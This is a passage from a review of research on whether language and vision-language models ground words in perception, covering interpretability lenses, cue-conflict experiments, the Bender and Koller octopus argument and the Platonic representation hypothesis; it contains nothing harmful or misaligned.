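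The same point explains part of the disagreement over convergence. Suharitdamrong and colleagues projected image and text activations from each layer into three dimensions. In the input-sequence design, the two groups started apart and merged in the last layers. But they compared image and text only at the same depth, so a visual token at layer 1 that resembled text from layer 16 would appear unlike text. The three-dimensional projection also shows only a small part of the activations.

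The groups never merged in the designs that inject images at later layers, which is unsurprising because the language model doesn't update those image vectors. But one of these designs performed almost as well on many tests, so a model can use an image without turning its vectors into something like text. The merging seems to be a by-product of putting images in the text sequence, although it may help with tasks such as reading.

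Suharitdamrong and colleagues also found that visual tokens change most in the late layers, while Ghosh and colleagues found that they settle early. Ghosh and colleagues measured the effective number of directions, which can stay constant while the vectors rearrange. Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities among the tokens. Both findings can be right if the late rearrangement has little effect on the caption.

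Researchers also disagree about whether visual tokens need to attend to each other after the encoder has combined them. Most information probably reaches the answer when text positions attend to visual tokens. Fan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues each trained models without attention between visual tokens. The table gives the scores with and without it. The two teams used different tests, so only the changes in score are comparable.

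| | Fan and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Kim and colleagues, 7B | Kim and colleagues, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58.7 → 58.7 | 68.5 → 67.0 | 65.9 → 50.2 |
| Text and charts | 36.9 → 35.4 | 31.8 → 27.6 | 27.4 → 10.7 |
| Vision-centred tasks | 54.0 → 37.2 | 45.0 → 40.8 | 39.3 → 24.9 |

Fan and colleagues call this processing redundant for most standard tasks, while Kim and colleagues call it critical. Their results for models with 7 billion weights are similar, with small losses on general questions and larger ones where position and detail matter. In the tests that Fan and colleagues call vision-centred, the model has to locate an object, which may explain the large loss. The collapse of the 3B model is harder to explain, since a smaller language model doesn't obviously need more exchange between patches.

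### What a lens cannot return

A lens built from text can return only text. It gives five words for any vector, whether or not those words capture what the vector contains. A vector $h$ can be split into a part along its nearest reference vector $r$ and a remainder at right angles to it. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of $h$ and $r$, then

$$\|h\|^2 = c^2\,\|h\|^2 + \|\text{remainder}\|^2$$

At a similarity of 0.1, the word's direction accounts for 1 per cent of the squared length, and at 0.5 for 25 per cent. The rest could be noise, or it could be visual detail that no caption describes, such as the exact curve of the crust. The lens cannot distinguish the two. A high share of interpretable tokens therefore shows that many visual tokens contain something a word can describe, but not that the words describe most of what the tokens contain, or that the model handles images in a language-like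 way.

DINOv2's visual tokens were interpretable at rates similar to those of the other encoders, but the captions were clearly worse. The share of interpretable tokens is evidently a poor measure of how much information about the picture reaches the language model.

Readability also depends on what the projector learned to do. In one pairing, Krojer and colleagues trained the projector on a spatial task instead of captions, and the share of interpretable tokens fell from 72 to 38 per cent. None of the five nearest words stayed the same. Replacing the three-layer projector with a linear map barely changed the share. Training from a new random starting point also barely changed it, but about half of the nearest words were different. Images therefore become word-like partly because training on captions pushes the projector towards vectors that resemble descriptions, and other training can push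 it elsewhere.

Interventions can detect content that lenses miss. Suharitdamrong and colleagues treated the visual tokens at one depth as a grid and removed the fastest changes from patch to patch, keeping the coarse pattern. In the input-sequence models, this most impaired reading text and charts, especially when done in the middle layers, and barely affected performance on general knowledge questions. The models therefore rely on fine spatial detail, which a list of nearby words would not have revealed. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the descriptions from LatentLens affect what a model does.

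Xie and Alanwar claim more broadly that anything without a name can't show up in either a model's own report or a probe. This is right about lenses but too strong for probes in general. A researcher who thinks to measure the angle of an edge can train a probe to predict it in degrees without having a word for each angle. Names do seem to matter for what models can say about images. In one study that Xie and Alanwar review, success on visual questions depended on whether the relevant thing had a name, and other models failed to tell whether two circles overlap.

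### Features shared by words and pictures

Single neurons or directions that respond to the same concept in pictures and in words provide a different kind of evidence. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues looked for such directions in a captioning model with a frozen language model, OPT-6.7B. The connector between the image encoder and the language model compresses each image into ten visual tokens.

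For a word such as "dog", they collected many photographs for which the model wrote that word. From each one they took the activation in layer 31 of 32, at the position where the model was about to produce "dog". They then approximated each activation $z$ as a sum of 20 shared vectors:

$$z \approx \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k u_k, \qquad a_k \ge 0$$

The vectors $u_k$ are the same for all photographs, but the amounts $a_k$ differ from one photograph to another. A penalty keeps most amounts small, so each photograph uses only a few vectors.

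Each $u_k$ can be described by the photographs with the largest $a_k$, which show what it responds to, and by the words it makes more likely, which the unembedding matrix gives. For one "dog" vector, these words included "black", "large" and "dark". Parekh and colleagues used CLIP to score how well the words of the most active vector fitted each of a set of new photographs. The average for "dog" was 0.61, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for captions written by people.

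The words fit the pictures better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The vectors also come from one layer before the end, at the point where the model is about to write a word, so we would expect to find something word-like there. The finding shows that differences between photographs of dogs survive up to that point in a form that also corresponds to words. It isn't evidence about the visual tokens themselves.

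Parekh and colleagues also review work on individual neurons. Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to certain concepts in images. Schwettmann and colleagues then found neurons inside a language model that turn high-level visual information into the corresponding text, and Pan and colleagues refined the method for finding them. Since these neurons are part of the language model, it must use at least some of the same components to process words and images.

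How far images and text share representations inside a model is an open question. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that the middle layers of language models place inputs with the same meaning close together, even across languages and media. But Shanbhag and colleagues cite a study in which models used different internal pathways for images and text. The same work suggests that visual information can arrive too late for the early layers that recall facts. A model might then recognise a person in a photograph but fail to recall a fact about them that it can recall when it reads their name.

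### When the image and the text disagree

Finding visual information inside a model doesn't show how much the model's answer depends on it. To test that dependence, Xie and Alanwar used a method from the study of human perception that gives a person two slightly different cues to the same quantity.

In the main experiment, a picture showed a blurred marker on a ruled line, and a sentence gave the marker's position as an interval. The picture had six levels of blur and noise, and the interval had six widths, from an exact value to half the length of the line. In the conflict trials, the two cues differed by 0.05 or 0.10 of the line's length. Where the model's answer fell between them shows how much weight it gave each cue.

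An ideal observer gives more weight to the more reliable cue. If the errors of both cues follow a bell curve, with typical sizes $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{text}}$, the best weight for the image is

$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{image}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{text}}^2}$$

If the image is typically off by 0.1 and the text by 0.2, the image should get a weight of 0.8. Unlike a bell curve, an interval rules out every value outside it, so Xie and Alanwar calculated a second ideal that treats all values inside the interval as equally likely and all others as impossible. They estimated the image's reliability from each model's errors when it had only the image.

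The table shows how strongly each model's weights followed the ideal ones. A slope of 1 means the model's weight rises by as much as the ideal weight does, and a slope of 0 means its weight does not change with reliability.

| Model | Slope, bell-curve ideal | Slope, interval ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
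| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but the increase was smaller than the appropriate ideal requires. The two models worst at reading the ruler also had the lowest slopes.

The average weights don't show how the models used the two cues. A model that copies the text on seven trials out of ten and uses only the image on the other three has an average image weight of 0.3, and so does a model that blends the cues with an image weight of 0.3 on every trial. Many of the answers look more like switching than blending, because between 39 and 78 per cent of them were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. A slope near 1 therefore wouldn't prove that a model combines evidence as an ideal observer does.

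The result also depends on how easy the picture is to read. Without the ruler, five of the models gave the image weights of only 0.00 to 0.07, although the ideal was up to 0.20. But with a clean picture and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image more weight than the text, at 0.70.

A second experiment set the picture against what a model has learned about the world. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for example by making a banana purple, and asked about the colour in two ways. One question named the banana and the other called it "the object". The models reported the unusual colour for 64 to 79 per cent of the clear images. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. In five of the six models, the relative effect of naming it grew as the researchers reduced the colour in the photograph. The picture therefore influenced the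 answer more than the object's name did, but the name had an effect that no change in the pixels can explain.

An earlier study that they cite suggests that such errors arise after the model has encoded the image correctly, when the image competes with prior knowledge. If so, a probe or a lens applied to the visual tokens could give the right colour while the model answers "yellow".

Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model, ignored its instructions when the arrangement of objects already identified the task. They tried to induce this neglect by adding a coloured square to the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of ten tasks. The model could have learned to identify the task from the square and ignore the instruction. After about 15,000 training steps, it still followed a conflicting instruction in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 93 per cent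 for a model trained without squares. Removing the square or changing its colour made almost no difference. The model could already follow instructions before this training, and Xie and Alanwar think that learning a second cue would therefore have reduced the loss very little. A visual cue can thus predict the task perfectly in every training image and still have little effect on what the model does.

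## What text alone can supply and what images add

The vision-language models in the previous section learned from pictures as well as text, so they can't show how much a model could learn about pies from text alone. According to one well-known argument, a model trained only on text can't even learn what "pie" means.

### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, that is, what people use the expressions to achieve. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents, then

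$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

One pair in this relation joins the words "Open the window!" to the wish that the listener open a particular window. The window is outside language. With its usually unstated third step written out, the argument runs:

1. A language model's training data contain only form.
2. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn that relation.
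4. Therefore a model trained only on form can't learn meaning.

This argument is harder to refute than the earlier one, which was based on a model's input and output. A chess program can compute with a board even though its input and output are only notation, but a programmer built the board into it. Bender and Koller ask how a learner that sees only notation could connect that notation to anything else.

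Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. The octopus listens in on the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, since a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus can't build the device because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. It repeats something B often wrote in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because A assumes the sender means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and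 Koller conclude that the octopus can't help, because it can't connect the words with sticks and bears.

The story's prediction about replies fit GPT-2, which answered Bender and Koller's plea about the bear with "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots, however, can give sensible advice, and their training text covers far more than two islanders' messages. Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner can avoid memorising if it finds a rule that covers new cases, as the predictor that tracks a lamp does. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning doesn't depend on the replies, because even an octopus that always answered well might be unable to pick out the coconut from a row of objects.

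In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which he compared to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He proposed grounding symbols in the senses. *Language writ large* applies this view to ChatGPT, arguing that language models lack any sensorimotor grounding. It suggests that some of their apparent coherence comes from constraints inherent in human language at large scale.

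### Replies to the premises

The first premise is too simple for some texts. Bender and Koller concede that public Java code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. A learner that could interpret these tests would have partial grounding. The language model that Jin and Rinard trained on programs had a similar advantage, because its training text included example inputs and outputs.

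Ordinary assertions may also help. In their review of the debate, Xie and Alanwar describe a formal result by Merrill and colleagues about learning from assertions in ungrounded text. If every expression in a language has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 3" does in arithmetic, a learner can emulate meaning from assertions alone. If an expression's value can vary with context, emulation can become uncomputable, so no program is guaranteed to succeed. English has many such expressions. For example, "the pie is in the oven" can be true of one kitchen and false of another. A learner might still recover a great deal of English in practice.

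Piantadosi and Hill reject the second premise. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, they hold that a state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states, and that a model can learn important parts of this from text. On this view, a state means "pie" partly because of its connections to states for crust, ovens and dessert. Bender and Koller accept that hidden activations capture similarity between words, but call this only a weak reflection of meaning. Both sides could therefore agree on every measurement of a model's activations and still disagree about whether the model has learned meaning.

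The third premise faces two objections. Søgaard argues that reference is probably learnable from raw text, because higher-order patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and kinds of data. If the relations among words match the relations among things, a learner could line up the two patterns, much as someone could label the towns on a blank map from a table of distances. This works only if the patterns match in only one way. A ring of twelve months fits the calendar equally well after any rotation, so a learner can't tell from the ring alone which point is January. Relations to words like "ski" and "beach" can help identify it, but then the larger pattern that includes those words must fit the world in only one way.

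Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the conditions for referring to things without having a body. Bisk and colleagues argue instead that utterances get their meaning from shared experience of the world. Lake and Murphy say that models trained on word distributions approximate human judgments of similarity but lack the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry.

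People on both sides often conflate three claims: that text conveys how things relate to each other, that images add perceptual detail, and that training on text or images gives a model representations that refer to things. The first two are easier to test than the third. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing the concepts in a text-only model with those in a grounded one. If researchers can't measure any difference, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters to those concepts.

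### Colour without sight

Colour is a good test of what text alone can supply, because people learn about it mainly by seeing. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between language models' representations of colours closely matched the differences people perceive, and more so in larger models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) repeated this result with two other text models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They also computed vectors for colours from how often they occur together in small photographs. All of these arrangements of colours roughly resembled CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match perceived differences.

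Text carries a good deal of information about which colours are similar. A model could learn this pattern of similarities from co-occurrence counts, as it could the circle of months, but the pattern doesn't include what any colour looks like. For example, a model could place orange between red and yellow without being trained on images of any of them.

People born blind show a similar limit. According to Xie and Alanwar, what blind people learn from language about how animals look matches sighted people's knowledge on most dimensions but diverges on colour. The colour studies measured relations among colour words, so a model could do well on them without representing which animals have which colour.

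### Rating flowers for smell

Colour words are a small part of the vocabulary. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings on 18 dimensions. Six dimensions concerned the senses, five concerned parts of the body used in action, and seven concerned neither. The models answered the same questions that earlier studies had put to people, such as how arousing the word "flower" is, how much one experiences a flower by smelling, and how much by moving the torso.

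They then compared how closely a model agreed with individual people to how closely people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on the study, identifies which models had learned from images.

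| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models' ratings were least often human-like for the senses and movement, as one would expect if text carries little information about either. Xu and colleagues also report that models with visual training came closer to human ratings on dimensions related to vision. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the correlation with human ratings of how strongly people experience something by sight was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For actions with the foot or leg, it was 0.38 and 0.58. Across all 18 dimensions, GPT-4's advantage tended to be larger for dimensions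 more closely related to vision in the human ratings.

This pattern is consistent with a benefit from images, but it doesn't show that images are the cause. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not made public, as the earlier version acknowledges. Gemini also learned from images but matched people on none of the sensory dimensions. A controlled test would compare two models that are identical except that only one was trained with images.

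An inaccurate rating also doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Many texts mention that flowers smell, so a text-only model could in principle rate "flower" high on smell. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. This may be because the models already held relevant information but didn't use it in their answers.

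*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, and reports a large and consistent gap between people's answers and those of 21 language models. It also finds features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, internal states and social life, so the gap is not simply due to an absence of such features.

### Learning to see from text

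Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, ran a more controlled test of what text contributes to vision. They trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on text, then connected each one to an image encoder. They gave every model the same visual training, on a million captioned images and 3.5 million further examples, about two million of which included images, so differences in the models' answers about pictures had to come from their size or the text they had read.

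Models trained on more text generally answered better, but the gain depended on the task. For reading text and charts in images, model size mattered much more than the amount of text. On tests of counting, spatial layout and similar skills, the largest models kept improving with more text, while the smaller ones levelled off early.

The kind of text also mattered. Han and colleagues trained 16 models of the same size, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. The models that did best on the tests of counting and layout were trained on either reasoning texts, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or descriptions of the visible world, such as writing about art and food. In further experiments with mixtures of texts, a little visual description was crucial, but adding more soon stopped helping, while adding more reasoning text continued to help.

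Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model two separate "visual priors". One is a general ability to reason, which transfers to pictures. The other is an ability to perceive, which comes from broad text and depends more on the image encoder and the visual training. This suggests that much of what text contributes to vision isn't specifically visual. A model that has learned from mathematics to combine facts can also combine facts about a picture, once an encoder has supplied them. Han and colleagues also found that models can use language to take shortcuts on visual tasks, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is using the picture better.

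Text-only models can produce pictures by writing code that draws them. Han and colleagues review work in which vision models trained on such drawings then worked on real photographs. A model has to get shapes and layout roughly right to write this code, although it may have learned much of this from drawing code written by people.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If text and images both reflect the same world, models trained on either might end up with similar representations. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, holds that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and different kinds of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of things; text and images correspond to the shadows.

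Unlike the features shared by words and pictures inside one vision-language model, this hypothesis concerns models trained separately. Their vectors differ in length and the axes mean nothing in common, so researchers can't compare them directly. They compare which items lie close together in each model. They give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model, find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in both, and work out the average overlap:

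$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\right|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of captioned pictures and $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of item $i$. The invented example below uses five pictures and $k = 2$.

| Item | Neighbours in the image model | Neighbours in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple pie | cherry tart, pizza | cherry tart, apple tree | 1 of 2 |
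| cherry tart | apple pie, pizza | apple pie, pizza | 2 of 2 |
| pizza | apple pie, cherry tart | apple pie, cherry tart | 2 of 2 |
| apple tree | fire engine, pizza | apple pie, cherry tart | 0 of 2 |
| fire engine | apple tree, cherry tart | apple tree, pizza | 1 of 2 |

The overlaps add up to 6 of 10, so the score is 0.6. That is only slightly above chance. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would average $k/(n-1) = 0.5$.

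Huh and colleagues compared language models and image models using captions and pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours for each item matched those of the image models. The match was closest for CLIP, as one would expect, since its image encoder was trained with captions. The highest score was about 0.16. The score was based on each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so chance is about 0.01 and perfect agreement is 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

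They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Imagine a world made up of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under some further conditions, the dot products of its vectors then equal pointwise mutual information, the measure of co-occurrence behind static embeddings, up to a constant:

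$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \text{PMI}(z_a, z_b) + c$$

Here $x_a$ is the picture or sentence produced by event $z_a$. Every event produces one picture and one sentence, so two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences. The image model and the text model therefore end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant.

The "model of reality" in this proof is a table of co-occurrences, though of events rather than words. If real models worked this way, their convergence would show that the co-occurrence statistics of text and of images have the same structure, not that the models had gone beyond those statistics.

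The proof requires that pictures and sentences carry the same information, which they don't. Huh and colleagues ask how a sentence could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or a picture the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information images and text share may limit how similar the models' representations can be, and they report that more detailed captions raised the similarity scores.

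*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) says the hypothesis "remains an observation" and offers a theorem. According to the theorem, two models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data show the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of that world. This may explain why language and image models match only partly, since ordinary text and photographs don't come in pairs that correspond in this way.

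### Tests of the scores

Similarity scores can rise without any real similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Some measures give unrelated vectors a high score when the vectors have many dimensions compared with the number of items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more comparisons make a high score by chance more likely. Two 32-layer models require 1,024 comparisons, while two 12-layer models require 144. Larger models tend to have both longer vectors and more layers, so their scores can rise for either reason.

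Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is a score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.50 with a $\tau$ of 0.40 becomes 0.17. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. Centred kernel alignment compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. After the correction, its correlation with language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and its scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour score's correlation with quality stayed near 0.85.

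On this evidence, as language models improve, their representations increasingly match those of image models in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues propose the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

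*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions how local these neighbourhoods are. With only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of an apple pie may be a pizza in both models because there is no other pie. Among millions of items, the models might make different but reasonable choices, with the image model picking a pie photographed from the same angle and the language model picking a caption about the same recipe.

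When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the agreement score between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. The lower scores are still well above chance, which also falls as the collection grows. But pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't eliminate agreement.

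As the collection grew, the agreement score between image and text models stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at one per cent of all items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about one per cent, so the original test and the one by Gröger and colleagues both measured fairly coarse agreement. At this level, better language models agree more with image models, but that trend disappeared with ten neighbours out of a million.

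The trend may also have ended for the strongest models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models departed from the line fitted to older ones. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by simpler tests of language prediction. They used the same image models throughout, and better image models might allow a closer match.

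Koepke and colleagues also tested whether missing description was the problem, by having Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large categorised collection. Agreement between the language and image models improved as the captions grew longer, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Measured by centred kernel alignment, which mostly reflects the broadest differences among the photographs, it reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two image models. Measured by the full ranking of distances, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent. They conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but organise the detail differently.

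One result from Koepke and colleagues fits this conclusion less well. Within single categories, where only fine distinctions remain, agreement reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level found between image models, so it doesn't simply fall as the distinctions get finer. They also concede that the nearest-neighbour score is lower for data in which one picture has many valid captions, even when the models agree.

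### Whether a matched representation refers

The studies of colour and of neighbours support the claim that text carries many relations among things, most clearly at the level of broad categories. The evidence that images add perceptual detail is weaker. It comes from word ratings that don't isolate the effect of images, and from image models, whose fine structure differs from that of language models.

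Neither line of evidence shows that a model's representations refer to anything. Researchers score the nearest-neighbour test using their own knowledge of which caption belongs to which picture. A language model could arrange its representations much as an image model does and still contain nothing that links "pie" to pictures of pies.

Bender and Koller describe a test that removes this help. A model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing connects the two. It must then answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They think the test is impossible to pass because the connection is missing from the training data. If Søgaard is right, a model could find the connection by matching patterns in the text to patterns in the photographs.

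Schnaus and colleagues matched images with language without any paired examples, but only on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 categories each. Koepke and colleagues, who cite this work, say that such results do not scale to realistic data. This is what we would expect if the two patterns share only their coarse structure. Success on realistic data would still require access to the photographs, so it would weaken the third premise without showing that a model trained on text alone had made the connection.

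Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, translation systems that learn from text in two languages without any paired sentences. They write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The same reply could be made about matching words to photographs, so even complete success might not end the dispute.

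Captioned pictures affect the argument more directly, because its first premise, that the model learns from text alone, no longer holds. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from text combined with perceptual data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. A caption under a photograph of a pie connects the word "pie" with how pies look. Captioned pictures show less about what "freedom" means, or what a speaker wants when saying "Open the window!"

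Philosophers have also described ways to refer to things without perceiving them. Xie and Alanwar recall Kripke's account, in which someone names a thing once and a chain of speakers passes the name on, and Putnam's point that a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still uses "elm" correctly because the community includes experts who can. A language model gets its words from the same community. Whether that makes it a link in Kripke's chain depends on what else a speaker needs, since Putnam's speaker has at least seen trees. Xie and Alanwar hold that text supplies the relations among words but not their content, which each person has to get from the senses.

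## Whether the internal computation resembles language

Whether or not a model's state for "pie" refers to pies, researchers can ask how its states are organised and whether that organisation resembles a language. People who call a model's internal computation language-like may mean any of four things:

- The hidden activations contain information about grammar, such as tense and number.
- The model computes in one human language, such as English, even when it reads and writes another.
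- The representations consist of parts combined by rules, as sentences consist of words.
- The representations are ones that the model can put into words when asked.

These claims need different tests, and one can be true when another is false. For example, a computer algebra program combines parts by rules but contains nothing about English verbs.

### Grammar across the layers

Older programs analysed text in fixed steps. They labelled each word's part of speech, then identified the structure of the sentence, the names in it, who did what to whom, and which expressions referred to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reports that probes find the same steps in BERT's layers, in the same order, although nobody built that order into the model.

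In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) extended this kind of work to six languages and to 25 models with up to 8 billion weights. They probed every layer for a word's lexeme, the dictionary word that "walk" and "walked" share, and for its inflection, such as the past tense that "walked" and "jumped" share.

Linear probes identified inflection reliably at every depth, with more than 90 per cent accuracy in most layers for five of the languages and 80 to 90 per cent for Turkish. Their accuracy on the lexeme began at 80 to 100 per cent in English and fell in later layers in every family of models. In Turkish it fell from 95 to 25 per cent. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features because these constrain which word forms can follow, and lose the exact word as its context becomes more important. They concede that the lexeme task is also harder, since it has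 far more possible answers.

They also ran Hewitt and Liang's control with random labels. For inflection, the probes did 40 to 60 percentage points better on the real labels than on random ones. For the lexeme, the difference was close to zero. The lexeme result is hard to interpret because naming a word's dictionary form largely involves memorising a label for each word, which is what the control measures.

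The inflection result is also limited, because the probes show that dozens of layers preserve information about inflection but not that they compute it. Accuracy was already high in the first layers, so much of the information probably comes from the input token, such as the "-ed" in "walked".

Li and Subramani tested whether they could change a word's inflection in a model's activations. They subtracted the average activation for past-tense forms from the average for "-ing" forms and added the difference to the activations for words like "jumped". In most models, adding a moderate multiple of the difference made the probe classify the word as an "-ing" form. But they measured only the probe's classification, not what the model wrote next, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this difference.

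### English in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues tested whether Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English, uses English as an internal intermediate language. They gave it prompts with one clear next word in another language, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. They read each layer with LogitLens, which applies the model's unembedding matrix to the layer's activations to score possible next words. In the middle layers, the English "flower" scored higher than the correct Chinese character, which overtook it only near the final layer.

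Wendler and colleagues concluded that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts in a region of the activation space that happens to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. This is weaker than concluding that the model translates into English and back. A concept shared by all languages may well lie nearest to a token from the language that dominated training.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) generalised this idea in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They proposed that a model maps different kinds of input, including different languages, arithmetic, code, images and sound, into one shared space, where the words nearest to a point belong to the model's dominant language. They also found that changing the shared representation using the dominant language affected outputs for other kinds of input.

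Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced which features were active when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. A feature here is a direction in activation space that responds to one recognisable thing. Mostly the same features represented smallness, the request for an opposite, and largeness in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. English still had an advantage because the shared features were more directly connected to English output words.

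The most direct intervention uses a newer lens. LogitLens treats every layer alike, which makes it less accurate further from the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study, corrected for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measured how a tiny change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, changes the last layer's activation at the same position and every later one. They averaged these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

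$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t'$ is the same position or a later one, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" rescales the vector. The lens gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging removes effects that occur in only one text. If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, the result would be LogitLens.

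Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector at each layer, a row of $W_U J_\ell$, so researchers can swap one word for another inside the model. They calculate how much of each of the two tokens' vectors an activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "big" and none of "long" ends up with 3 units of "long" and none of "big".

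Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens returned 大, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". When the researchers replaced the vectors labelled "big" and "bigger" with those labelled "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). The English-labelled vectors therefore affected the Chinese answer in a way the researchers could predict.

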